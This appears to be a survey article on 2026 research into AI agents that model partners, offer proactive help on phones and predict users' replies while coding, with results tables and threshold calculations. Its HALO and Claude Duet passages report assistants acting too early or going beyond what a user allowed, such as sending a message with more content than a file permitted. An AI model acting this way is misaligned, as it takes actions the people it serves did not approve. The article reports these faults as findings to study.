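An agent can correctly predict its partner's next action and still respond too late. Language-model agents often choose a skill, such as chopping ingredients or washing plates, and carry it out over many steps. If an agent is washing plates and its partner starts washing them too, the agent may notice but still finish before making a new plan. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, designed BayesBeliefAgent to address this delay. They tested it in August 2026 in a version of Overcooked with burritos.

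The agent uses Bayesian updating to estimate which skill the partner is carrying out, much as ROTE weighs its programs. Its starting confidence in a skill is proportional to *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of times the partner seems to have completed that skill earlier in the game. It then updates that confidence using at most the last ten steps. The agent doesn't know how its partner carries out a skill, so it estimates the probability of each step from how it would carry out the skill itself.

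The agent interrupts its own skill if the partner's recent actions have a combined probability below 0.04 under the skill it currently attributes to the partner. It must also have favoured that skill for three updates in a row, with a confidence of at least 0.65, and it waits at least six steps between interruptions. These conditions keep it from abandoning its work whenever the partner takes an odd step.

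Suppose the partner is going to either wash plates or chop, and both seem equally likely at first. The sink and the chopping board are in the same direction. The partner takes five steps that way, each with a probability of 0.9 if it is going to wash plates and 0.5 if it is going to chop. The agent is now 95 per cent confident that the partner will wash plates. Then the partner walks past the sink, a step with a probability of 0.1 if it is going to wash plates and 0.9 if it is going to chop. The agent's confidence that the partner will wash plates falls to 68 per cent, and the combined probability of the six steps if the partner is going to wash plates is 0.059, so the agent carries on.

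Another step past the sink brings the combined probability down to 0.0059, and the agent stops what it is doing. It then updates its belief, now giving chopping a probability of 81 per cent, and asks its language model for a new plan. The agent has to check for a contradiction before it updates, because afterwards it might already favour chopping and the partner's steps would no longer look surprising.

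Goel and colleagues measured how often an agent correctly estimated its partner's skill but chose or continued a skill that did not complement it. They call this the belief-action gap. The comparison agent in the table could estimate the partner's skill but did not interrupt its own skill when the partner changed.

| Kitchen | Correct estimates, both agents | Gap without interruption | Gap with interruption |
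|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 78–79% | 41% | 20% |
| Ring-shaped | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| Divided (Forced Coordination) | 60–61% | 47% | 42% |

The two agents understood their partners almost equally well, so the improvement came from acting on the estimate sooner. Riemer and colleagues had found a similar gap in rock-paper-scissors, but in the kitchen part of the gap comes from timing, because the agent chose its skill before the partner changed. The measure depends on a list of which skills complement each other, which the researchers fixed in advance, and does not account for what the kitchen needs at that moment.

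The effect on scores was largest in the open kitchen. With partners that had different preferences about plating food and washing plates, an agent with no estimate of the partner's skill scored 1,080. Giving the estimate to the language model as extra information raised the score to 1,190. Using the estimate only to decide when to interrupt raised the score to 1,405, and doing both raised it to 1,533. A language model can't use information about its partner's actions until it is prompted for a new plan.

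Adding interruptions to an agent that already had the estimate clearly improved the score in only two of seven settings. In the open kitchen with the same partners, making a new plan every ten steps worked nearly as well as waiting for a contradiction, scoring 1,490, but it interrupted the agent 43 times per game instead of twice. The main advantage of waiting may be that it requires fewer calls to the language model.

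In the divided kitchen, where the cooks have to pass things to each other, BayesBeliefAgent averaged between 9 and 18 points, so better timing hardly mattered. Goel and colleagues attribute the low scores to the planner, which often failed to find a useful plan there. An agent trained specifically for this game, described in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), scored higher in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group.

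### What a partner is able to do

BayesBeliefAgent judges a partner's actions by how it would carry out the same skill itself. A partner who can't lift a heavy pot, or has to take a longer route to the sink, might seem to be changing plans when it is not. Even a person watching would find it hard to tell whether a partner who never lifts the pot can't lift it or just prefers other jobs. The difference affects which jobs a helper should leave to that partner.

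*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a partner's abilities from finished tasks. The method represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as being able to chop, and generates 500 possible lists. For each list, it plans how the team would have done the task if the partner had those abilities, and keeps the list if the plan resembles what happened. It then attributes to the partner any ability that appears in more than half of the lists it has kept. The method needs no earlier experience with similar partners, and its estimate can be used in a different task.

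In a simulated home with 20 abilities, the estimates were almost entirely correct after five tasks. At first, the simulated human had to correct about 75 per cent of the robot's actions because they did not fit the human's plan. By the end, this had fallen to under 30 per cent for a human with most abilities and under 5 per cent for one with few. The less able human could do so few things that there was little doubt about who should do what.

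In Overcooked, the agent was wrong about roughly two of its partner's ten abilities after five tasks. It gave its partner fewer impossible jobs, but two of the three kinds of partner had to correct it nearly as often as before. A cook who can chop both lettuce and tomato may start with either, so the agent can't predict which from a list of abilities alone.

The method was less accurate with people. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games in which 15 people played with restrictions, such as not being allowed to pick up vegetables. The original method got between 46 and 75 per cent of the abilities wrong, depending on the restrictions, while guessing at random would get half of them wrong. It rejected many correct lists of abilities because people did not follow the one plan it had calculated for each list. Comparing each game with up to 50 plans per list reduced the errors to between 27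 and 39 per cent. The researchers made these estimates from recordings, so they did not test whether an agent that used them would have been a better partner.

### Partners who adapt

Dodampegama and Sridharan simulated the human with a logic program, and the October 2026 study used a language model. Goel and colleagues used trained programs with fixed preferences and list human partners as future work. Simulated partners let researchers run thousands of games, but they may adapt less than people do, or in different ways.

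Carroll and colleagues found that their agent had a smaller advantage over other agents when paired with real people than with a simulated human. They suggest that this was because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. Some of those agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep that route clear. The simulated human could not learn this. A test with a partner that never adapts can therefore exaggerate the benefit of prediction, because the partner keeps running into problems that a person would learn to avoid.

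People may also change what they do without changing the score. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes a study in which people who played Overcooked with an AI tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the AI, while the team's performance stayed about the same. A model trained on games between two people might not predict this division of work.

Newer studies with people measure more than the score. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played with six kinds of AI partner and rated, among other things, whether each partner adapted to them and whether it got in their way. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* had people play four-minute games, partly to give partners time to adapt to each other. At the same speed, the 400-step games common in earlier work would last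 40 seconds.

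## Phone assistants that offer help before they are asked

A proactive assistant acts or offers help without being asked. On a phone, it can track which apps the user opens, read incoming messages and guess what the user will want done. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user with a half-finished shopping list whose roommate texts that they are out of soap. A proactive assistant adds soap to the list, while an ordinary one waits to be asked.

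A phone assistant can easily add soap to a shopping list, but it is harder to judge whether the user wants the help, since they may have bought soap on the way home. A wrong prediction by a kitchen helper leaves the flour on the shelf, while one by a phone assistant also takes up the user's attention, perhaps many times a day.

### When an offer is worth making

Suppose that wanted help is worth *B* to the user, an unwanted offer costs *C*, and silence counts as zero. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the help, the average value of an offer is:

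*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*), so the assistant should make the offer only if its confidence is above that threshold.

Offering to add soap to the list might save a second trip to the shop (*B* = 4), while an unwanted offer is one more notification to dismiss (*C* = 1). The threshold is therefore 0.2. At 50 per cent confidence, the assistant should make the offer, for an average gain of 1.5. If the user is in a job interview and the assistant could offer to sort old photos, the help is worth little (*B* = 1) and the interruption does more harm (*C* = 3), so the threshold is 0.75. At the same 50 per cent confidence, this offer would lose 1 on average.

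This idea is older than language models. As Nathani and colleagues recount, Eric Horvitz argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) that whether an agent intervenes should depend on how confident it is and how bad an error would be. Horvitz later helped develop Gumbo, the assistant built on general user models, which follows the same principle. A user who set the MIT calendar agent's "do-it" threshold at 0.8 was in effect treating an unwanted action as four times as bad as a wanted one was good.

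An assistant that acts without asking saves the user a reply but makes mistakes worse. Suppose it could order the soap itself, and that doing so has a value of 5 if the user wants the soap and −9 if not. Compared with making an offer, ordering gains 1 if the user wants the soap and loses 8 if not, so it is better only when *p* is above 8/9, or about 0.89. When *p* is between 0.2 and 0.89, the assistant should ask first.

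### A simulated phone and its user

The Proactive Agent Research Environment, or PARE, is a simulated phone with nine main apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and taxis. One language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. Nathani and colleagues argue that a test has to let the user and assistant respond to each other, because an assistant changes what its user does next. Earlier tests mostly gave the assistant a fixed record or a written description of what a user had done.

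Each app is a finite-state machine whose states are the screens a person would see. To send a message, the simulated user must open the messaging app, search for the conversation, open it and send the message. The assistant doesn't have to go through the screens, because software on a real phone could call the same functions directly.

The user starts with a goal in plain English, such as adding a meeting with Alice to the calendar, and the assistant has to infer it. In each turn, the user takes one action and then the assistant responds. The assistant is notified of everything the user does and receives the full text of new emails and messages. The user gets only a shortened notification of them, as on a real phone, and can't see what the assistant is looking up.

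While observing, the assistant can take up to five steps per turn. It can read information in any app but can't change anything. It ends its turn by waiting or by proposing a task. It is instructed to propose something specific and to stay silent when uncertain. For example, it should offer to find a time for the meeting Bob has asked for, rather than to "help with Bob's email."

If the user accepts, the assistant can use every function of every app to do the task, and it reports back when it finishes. If the user refuses, it goes back to observing. In the soap example from the paper's introduction, the assistant changes the list without asking, but in the test it would have to propose adding soap first.

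In one scenario, the user has saved several apartments and receives an email about the budget for the search. The assistant reads the whole email, checks the saved apartments and lists those that cost too much. It offers to remove them and does so once the user agrees.

A language model wrote most of the material for the 143 scenarios, and the researchers checked each one. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the user, with instructions to be extremely strict about accepting proposals. Each run lasted at most ten turns.

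### Results for seven models

Nathani and colleagues ran every scenario four times with each model. The acceptance rate is the share of proposals that the user accepted. The success rate is the share of runs that ended with the phone in the state the user's goal required, and the last column gives the share of scenarios in which all four runs succeeded.

| Assistant | Turns with a proposal | Acceptance rate | Success rate | Success in all four runs |
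|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% | 16.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 35.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 10.0% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

The top four were leading commercial models of 2025. The other three are open models small enough that they might run on the phone, which would keep the user's data there. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude succeeded equally often, but Claude interrupted the user about a third less.

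The threshold rule can be used to estimate roughly whether these proposals would do more good than harm. If each accepted proposal does 4 units of good and every other proposal does 1 unit of harm, all the models except Gemma do more good than harm, because their acceptance rates are above 20 per cent. If an accepted proposal does 1 unit of good and any other does 3 units of harm, only Claude's proposals are worthwhile on average. GPT-5's would do net harm, even though the user accepted 70 per cent of them. A good average can also hide bad offers, such as poor guesses about shopping from an assistant that is nearly always right about meetings.

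Nathani and colleagues score an accepted proposal as +1 and a rejected one as −1 in their mathematical description of the test, and they suggest training assistants on such scores. These values make *B* and *C* equal, so an assistant trained on this score alone would learn to make any offer more likely to be accepted than rejected. This rule would work in the soap example but not in the job interview example.

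An assistant may fail at a task after the user accepts its offer. The user accepted 63.7 per cent of Qwen's proposals, but Qwen's success rate was only 18.5 per cent. Nathani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that small models have more trouble carrying out tasks than guessing what the user wants. They suggest having a small model on the phone observe the user and calling on a larger one only after the user accepts, though they did not test this. Failed tasks also raise the threshold for making an offer. If an assistant completes only half of the tasks that users want, help worth 4 is worth 2 on average, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.33. It rises further if failed attempts create problems that the user has to fix.

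The better assistants tended to look up more information before deciding. The four commercial models took about 20 read-only actions per scenario, compared with fewer than 9 for Gemma. GPT-5 looked up as much as Claude but made proposals more than twice as often, so they differed in how they used the information.

### Offers that come too early

The simulated user sometimes looked for more information before answering a proposal. Suppose the assistant reads an email asking for a meeting and offers to schedule it. The user has seen only the sender and subject line, so they open the email before deciding. Nathani and colleagues count this as a sign that the proposal came too early. It happened with 17.8 per cent of Claude's proposals, 23.4 per cent of GPT-5's and 74.7 per cent of Gemma's.

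In roughly two thirds or more of these cases, the run ended before the user answered. The ten-turn limit therefore makes early proposals look worse than they might be on a real phone, where the user could come back to them later. When the user did answer one of the commercial models after looking around, they accepted the proposal much more often than they rejected it.

The threshold rule compares offering now with never offering, but an assistant can also wait and offer later. Suppose again that *B* = 4 and *C* = 1, with a 60 per cent chance that the user wants the meeting scheduled. An immediate offer is worth 2.0 on average. If the user's next few taps will show for certain whether they want it, waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Waiting is then better unless the delay reduces that value by more than 0.4 on average, even though the assistant's confidence is three times the threshold.

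Results also depend on which model plays the user. On 50 of the scenarios, replacing GPT-5-mini with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the user cut the acceptance rate for Claude's own proposals from 79.8 to 49.5 per cent, and for GPT-5's from 70.7 to 34.7 per cent, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to how often real people would say yes. With Claude as the user, no assistant succeeded more than 26 per cent of the time. With Qwen as the user, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate, at 44.5 per cent against Claude's 36.5. The order by success rate changed with the user, although Nathani and colleagues write that the ranking of the assistants stayed the same. Claude did have the highest acceptance rate with every user.

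### Predicting intentions from taps

PARE's assistants have no information about their users beyond what is on the phone and what happens during the run. *Act2Intention*, by Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), instead uses a person's history to predict what they will do next. A smartphone manufacturer recorded 90 volunteers for two months in 2024. Whenever they switched apps, a box appeared where they briefly described what they were about to do, such as ordering a latte without ice. The recorder then saved screenshots and every tap, swipe and typed word until the next switch.

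This produced 13,149 stated intentions. Language models generated another 59,362, some based on profiles of the 90 volunteers and others on made-up people. A program carried out most of the generated intentions on simulated phones to produce the taps that went with them. The generated intentions were used only for training. Ten students rated samples for realism on a scale of one to five without knowing their source. Real intentions averaged 4.19, those based on volunteers' profiles 3.91, and those based on made-up people 3.55.

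The system makes a prediction in three steps:

1. A vision-language model compares the screen before and after each action and describes the action in a short sentence that names the app and the purpose.
2. A language model divides the list of descriptions into groups and states the intention behind each group.
3. Another language model reads the last 50 intentions, the time and a profile of the user, and predicts the next intention.

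When the user next wakes the phone, the predicted task appears as a suggestion. If the user accepts, the system carries it out, using a similar task from the user's past as a guide.

After training, two of the four models divided the actions into groups perfectly. This was easier than it sounds, because in the real data a new intention began whenever the user switched apps, and the descriptions name the app. The summaries in the second step still helped. A trained Qwen model predicted the right category of intention 50.0 per cent of the time from them, but only 8.5 per cent directly from the descriptions of individual actions.

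The best model for prediction, a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, chose the right category 54.2 per cent of the time, up from 37.8 per cent before training. This is far better than guessing at random among the roughly 120 categories the researchers had defined. When the system had to predict an intention, such as ordering a drink, and also carry it out, it succeeded at most 22.7 per cent of the time. When it was given the user's actual intention, it succeeded 47.6 per cent of the time, so more than half of the tasks would fail even if every prediction were correct.

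Yan and colleagues added a check in which a language model rates its confidence in each prediction, and the system shows only those rated 0.60 or higher. Under the rule, a threshold of 0.60 is right when an unwanted suggestion does one and a half times as much harm as a wanted one does good. The ratings must also be accurate, meaning that the user wants about 60 per cent of the suggestions rated 0.60.

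Someone who plays a game on the train every morning is easy to predict, but doesn't want an assistant to play it for them. Here *B* is zero, so an offer isn't justified however confident the assistant is in its prediction. Yan and colleagues did not test whether people found the suggestions useful or when best to show them.

### What people accept

In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people judge what ten newer models did in 400 scenarios about the lives of 50 invented people. Each scenario is a sequence of four to six events, such as emails, payments and calendar changes. The researchers stopped the scenario after one of the events and let the model look things up, then either take one action or do nothing. Every scenario has at least one point where help would come too early and another where it would come too late.

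The assistant cannot decide what to do from the events alone, because at least one important fact is in a database or a text file. Before a trip, for example, a database might show that some supplies are missing, and a file might list who may authorise a purchase. These facts could justify sending a reminder but not buying the supplies.

The judges decided whether each of 8,000 responses was acceptable. Doing nothing was acceptable if it suited the situation. If the judges rejected an action, they recorded whether it was too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much. The table shows seven of the ten models.

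| Model | Did nothing | Too early | Did too much | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.6% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 26.3% | 14.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 30.4% |

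Of the 3,575 responses the judges rejected, 61.2 per cent came too early, did too much, or both. The two best models also did nothing most often. A third model, Qwen 3.5 9B, did nothing 20.6 per cent of the time, but only 41.5 per cent of its responses were acceptable, so doing nothing helps only at the right moments.

Pei and colleagues compared the two Gemini models at 623 points where the judges had assessed both. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted 28.9 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its extra actions raised its share of acceptable responses by 5.9 points, but acting when doing nothing would have been acceptable lowered that share by 20.7 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash used an average of 16.7 commands to look things up before a justified decision to do nothing, slightly more than before an action that the judges accepted.

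Most models in the test behaved as if interruptions were less disruptive than the judges thought. However, the exact share of early offers depends on the test's design, because the researchers included moments in every scenario when any offer would be too early. Such moments may be more or less common in real phone use.

Whether an action did the right amount depended on details. In one scenario, a file gave permission to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent exactly that, and the judge accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the judge considered excessive. Among actions that were rejected despite good timing, 76 per cent of those that changed something outside the assistant's own notes and drafts, such as sending a message or paying, did too much, while about half of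 the reminders did too little. Reminders were acceptable more often when the model had found something in the database or files (59.0 per cent) than when it had not (40.8 per cent).

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most tests of proactive assistants use automatic scores. Pei and colleagues checked whether two small Qwen models could replace their human judges. The models agreed with the human verdicts 48.5 and 51.3 per cent of the time before training, and 56.0 and 54.8 per cent after training on 7,600 of the verdicts. The judges accepted about 55 per cent of all responses, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would agree with them about as often as the trained models did. Training also made the models worse at identifying what was wrong with a response.

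These models had nine and four billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so a larger model might judge better. It is also unclear how well any judge could do, because only one person assessed each response and people may often disagree. Two reviewers checked each scenario before the experiment, and they disagreed about whether to approve it in 41 per cent of cases.

### Why the benefit and the cost are hard to measure

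The threshold rule needs only the ratio of *C* to *B*, but even that is hard to estimate because it varies between people. Pei and colleagues note that a borderline offer can be useful to one person and intrusive to another. Their judges had similar backgrounds, so the verdicts reflect a narrow range of tastes. The ratio also varies for the same person from hour to hour. The simulated users in PARE don't get tired or distracted, and they don't differ in how much they trust the assistant.

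An accepted offer shows that the user expected some benefit, but not how much. A reminder that saves the user a minute counts as one acceptance, and so does a reminder that keeps them from missing a flight. There is even less evidence about offers the assistant never makes, because users seldom report help they would have liked.

The harm an interruption does also depends on earlier ones. Pei and colleagues reset the phone before each response, so their test can't measure how people feel about the tenth unwanted reminder of the day. If an assistant loses its user's trust by overstepping once, as in the experiment by Oh and colleagues, the user may ignore good offers afterwards, and the harm from the mistake then includes all the help they miss.

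An assistant could estimate how much an unwanted suggestion bothers its user, relative to how much a wanted one helps, from which suggestions the user tolerates. Suppose someone turns off a kind of suggestion that is right 60 per cent of the time but keeps another that is right 80 per cent of the time. If both kinds are about equally useful and disruptive, the accuracy at which suggestions become worthwhile for this person is between 60 and 80 per cent, so an unwanted suggestion bothers them between 1.5 and 4 times as much as a wanted one helps. This estimate would take a while, and the user would get some bad suggestions in the meantime.

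### The assistants of autumn 2026

OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September 2026. A Dot is an assistant with its own computer and browser in the cloud, and it can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot monitors ongoing work, suggests or completes next steps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. A Dot also tracks the same work across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams.

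Between conversations, a Dot can review connected apps and run scheduled checks, but OpenAI's help pages limit this research to read-only access, as Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. The observing assistant in PARE works under the same restriction. The restriction limits the harm from a wrong guess, since the worst result of unasked research is usually a useless message.

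OpenAI first offered Dots only on its more expensive plans, partly because they need a lot of computing power. On 2 December, it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Dots can now also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and Plus users in the United States can make purchases in ChatGPT if they approve them.

Anthropic announced its own proactive assistant, Claude Duet, on 21 October in *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), with a waiting list for paying subscribers in the United States. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, the assistant sends a briefing every morning, drafts next steps and then stays quiet until something needs the user's attention. It works with more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, including Gmail, Slack and the payment service Stripe.

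The page illustrates this with the owner of a chain of cafés. Overnight, Duet has summarised a customer's changes to a contract, drafted refunds for wrong deliveries and filled in a form for a health permit. It asks before paying the $640 fee and before sending a presentation to an investor. After the payment, it reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on one of two dates, but the example shows no separate approval for this request. On HALO's scale, a message to the county would probably count as carrying out an action rather than preparing one. The request commits the owner to being ready on those dates, though they may well be glad of it.

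Duet runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which gave acceptable responses 69.8 per cent of the time in HALO. Duet has its own instructions and tools, so it could do better or worse with real users.

Headlines presented OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet as answers to Muse, a rival agent from Meta (e.g. Bonifacic, 2026, *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*). The three companies are thus competing over assistants that start work on their own, but in HALO the most common fault was starting too early or going too far.

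Ortiz describes the reception of Dots as generally positive. In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026), an early user, writes that he read OpenAI's email several times and struggled to see what was new, because he already used AI with access to his documents, correspondence and calendar. He set up a Dot for his business anyway, and after a few days he began to see a difference, because he no longer had to start every conversation himself.

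## A coding agent that predicts the user's reply to a draft

A user who asks a coding agent for a program may leave out much of what the program should do. The agent can ask about the gaps, or guess and let the user correct the result. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do some of this correcting itself. The agent writes a draft and predicts the user's reply. If it expects a complaint, it revises the draft before showing it to the user.

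The method, CToM, also covers maths problems and writing. In the coding tests, the opening request gives the first lines of a Python function, including its name and inputs, but not everything the function must do. A language model with the full specification plays the user.

### One program from request to submission

On each turn, the agent writes a short plan and then chooses to ask, draft or commit. If it asks, it sends the user one question. If it drafts, it writes a complete program and then the reply it expects, in the user's voice. Fixed rules check the predicted reply for signs of dissatisfaction, such as "wrong", "instead" or a question mark. If there are any, the agent revises the draft and predicts the reply again, up to three times. It then shows the user the draft. If it commits, it submits the last program the user saw and the conversation ends.

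Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent for a function that adds up each customer's orders. She wants the totals sorted from largest to smallest, in whole euros and without refunds, but doesn't say so. The agent asks how to sort the totals, and she answers "largest first".

The agent then writes a draft that puts the smallest total first, and predicts that she will reply, "This is the wrong way round." She has already told it which order she wants, so it can fix the mistake without asking her. It reverses the order, and she never sees the first draft.

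For the new draft, the agent predicts that the shop owner will reply "What about refunds?" Nothing she has said answers that. The agent's instructions tell it to ask her when a predicted reply exposes an unknown requirement, but the software that runs the conversation doesn't allow a question at this point. It always requires another draft when the agent predicts a dissatisfied reply. The agent tidies the code, predicts "ok" and shows her the result. She replies that she wants whole euros.

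Now the agent can ask whether refunds count. In the paper's equations, a new turn starts from the visible conversation without the hidden predictions, so the agent has to notice the gap again while planning. It asks, she says to leave refunds out, and it writes a draft with both changes. It predicts she will reply "ok", she does, and it commits.

### Why the prediction is only a guess

The agent's instructions describe a predicted reply as "a prediction, not confirmation". The same model writes both the program and the reply, without hearing from the user in between. If it predicts "Leave refunds out", it may be right, but another shop owner might want refunds subtracted. An agent that treated the prediction as the user's actual reply would become more confident with no new information, and it would no longer see a reason to ask.

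A predicted "ok" is also weak evidence that the draft is right, because an agent that has misread the request can write the wrong program and then predict that the user will be happy with it.

Zeng and colleagues label each predicted reply so that the agent can distinguish it from the user's messages. They also forbid the agent from including an assumed answer in a question, because a hurried user might accept it. But a guess can still get into the code during a revision the user doesn't see. For example, if the agent predicts a complaint about refunds and has to redraft immediately, it may add a rule the user never gave.

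### Training and results

The agent learns to predict replies by training on the simulated user's actual replies. The simulated user normally sees only the final draft of each turn, so after the conversation the researchers also ask it how it would have replied to each discarded draft. Training makes the agent more likely to write those replies itself. Few real users would agree to review every discarded draft.

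The agent also learns by reinforcement, from this reward:

reward = share of tests passed − 0.01 × effort

Effort is scored from 0 to 1. Half of the score depends on the number of messages from the user, 40 per cent on how much the agent shows the user and 10 per cent on how much the user writes. Drafts the user doesn't see add nothing to the score. The agent has four conversations for each task, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. Effort can change the reward by only 0.01, so it matters mainly when the programs pass the same number of tests.

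All versions started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One baseline was that model without further training. Another, "naive GRPO", had the same reward as CToM but replied to the user without predictions or hidden drafts. Other versions of CToM left out the prediction training, the effort penalty or both, but still wrote predicted replies and revised their drafts. The table shows the coding results, with standard errors of about three points for the share of tests passed.

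| Version | Tests passed | Agent's visible turns | User's replies | Tokens written by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.0% | 1.65 | – | – |
| Naive GRPO | 48.9% | 2.01 | – | – |
| CToM | 51.1% | 3.57 | 2.57 | 68.6 |
| CToM without effort penalty | 54.4% | 3.98 | 2.98 | 77.5 |
| CToM without prediction training | 47.0% | 3.78 | 2.78 | 73.4 |
| CToM without either | 48.1% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 82.4 |

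CToM's lead over naive GRPO in coding is smaller than one standard error, so it could be due to chance. The lead in maths is clearer, with CToM solving 79.6 per cent of problems and naive GRPO 74.1 per cent.

CToM also required more from the user. Naive GRPO stopped after its first program and took almost exactly two turns, which leaves room for one user reply; CToM needed two or three. Zeng and colleagues compare user effort only among the versions of CToM, because the baselines never used feedback to improve a program. Some users might prefer to answer one message and get a slightly worse program.

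### Better predictions or more checking

Extra checking does not seem to explain the gain. The version of CToM without prediction training or an effort penalty revised its drafts but did no better than naive GRPO, which could write just as much per turn. Adding prediction training raised the share of coding tests passed from 48.1 to 54.4 per cent without the effort penalty, and from 47.0 to 51.1 per cent with it. Maths and writing scores also rose in both cases. The coding differences are modest compared with their standard errors, which don't include variation between training runs.

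With prediction training, the word overlap between predicted and actual replies in coding rose from 14.0 to 43.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, while it stayed at about 13 without the training. Some of this rise may come from the agent learning that a satisfied simulated user just says "ok".

It is less clear that better predictions caused the better code. In maths, hidden revisions improved answers more after prediction training, but the researchers don't report this measure for coding. In conversations where the agent's first program failed a test, CToM passed 46.2 per cent of tests by the end, compared with 40.5 per cent without prediction training. By then the user had replied to the faulty program, so the agent may have become better at using replies as well as predicting them. Switching off hidden revision in a trained agent would help separate the two effects.

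### When to ask

Suppose answering a question takes the user 1 unit of effort, and finding and correcting a wrong guess takes 5. If the agent is 70 per cent sure how to treat refunds, guessing takes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units of the user's effort on average, so the agent should ask. At 90 per cent, the average falls to 0.5, so it should guess. An agent can decide whether to offer unrequested help in a similar way. If the user might not notice a wrong guess, the agent should ask even when it is fairly sure.

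CToM can't make this calculation, because it predicts a single reply without estimating its probability and uses predictions only for drafts. After training, it asked a question in 2.9 per cent of its coding decisions, compared with 27.0 per cent for the version trained only on test results. It mostly showed a program and waited for a correction. When the researchers rewarded more varied choices, questions rose to 20.6 per cent of decisions and the share of tests passed fell to 48.9 per cent. Well-chosen questions might still help, because that reward encouraged variety rather than good questions.

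Questions matter more when a job has many hidden requirements. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client first, then had to build the software without further contact. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 per cent of the tasks without asking anything, 49 per cent after asking, and 75 per cent when it had all the requirements from the start. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 per cent after asking. Depending on the model, agents still misdescribed 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

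Agents also have to choose which questions to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves what to ask. An older method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs for one request and asks about differences in their behaviour. Two programs that treat refunds differently would give the shop owner different totals, so this method could reveal that refunds matter. ClarifyGPT also asks many unnecessary questions, which CONTRA filters out. With at most five questions per task, CONTRA balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than the other methods for all four agents tested.

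### Asking now for a later task

CToM's reward covers one conversation, so a question that would help only next month takes effort and brings no reward. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that serve the same person for a long time ask such questions. They gave 20 invented people a total of 284 lasting preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, and hid these preferences from the agents. They chose preferences that go against what a helpful agent would normally do, so sensible guesses should usually fail.

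Each agent first helped each simulated user with 22 to 38 everyday tasks. The user revealed a preference only if the agent asked a question that matched it. In one conversation, an agent sent a message and then asked whether it should draft similar messages for review in future. It learned that the user wanted this for all editorial or culturally sensitive messages. Later the user went offline, and the agent faced one new task for each preference. Its first relevant action had to be right because the user could not correct it.

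Eight leading models of spring 2026 got 15.0 to 23.7 per cent of these later tasks right. When given the relevant preference, they got 82.5 to 96.7 per cent right. Telling them they could ask about lasting preferences helped little. The best result was 32.0 per cent, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six of the eight models asked at most one such question every seven sessions.

Wu and colleagues then told the agents to ask one question about a lasting preference in every session. Seven models did so almost every time, but only 6.0 to 10.4 per cent of their questions matched a hidden preference. There were two sessions for each preference, so a person with 14 preferences would answer about 28 questions, and the agent would learn roughly two of the 14 preferences. These seven models usually applied what they had learned, so their main problem was knowing what to ask.

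The test makes useful questions hard to find. For about 28 per cent of the preferences, none of the earlier tasks called for a related action. The simulated user also had "no strong preference" about anything not on the list, but a real person might have given a useful answer.

### Simulated and real users

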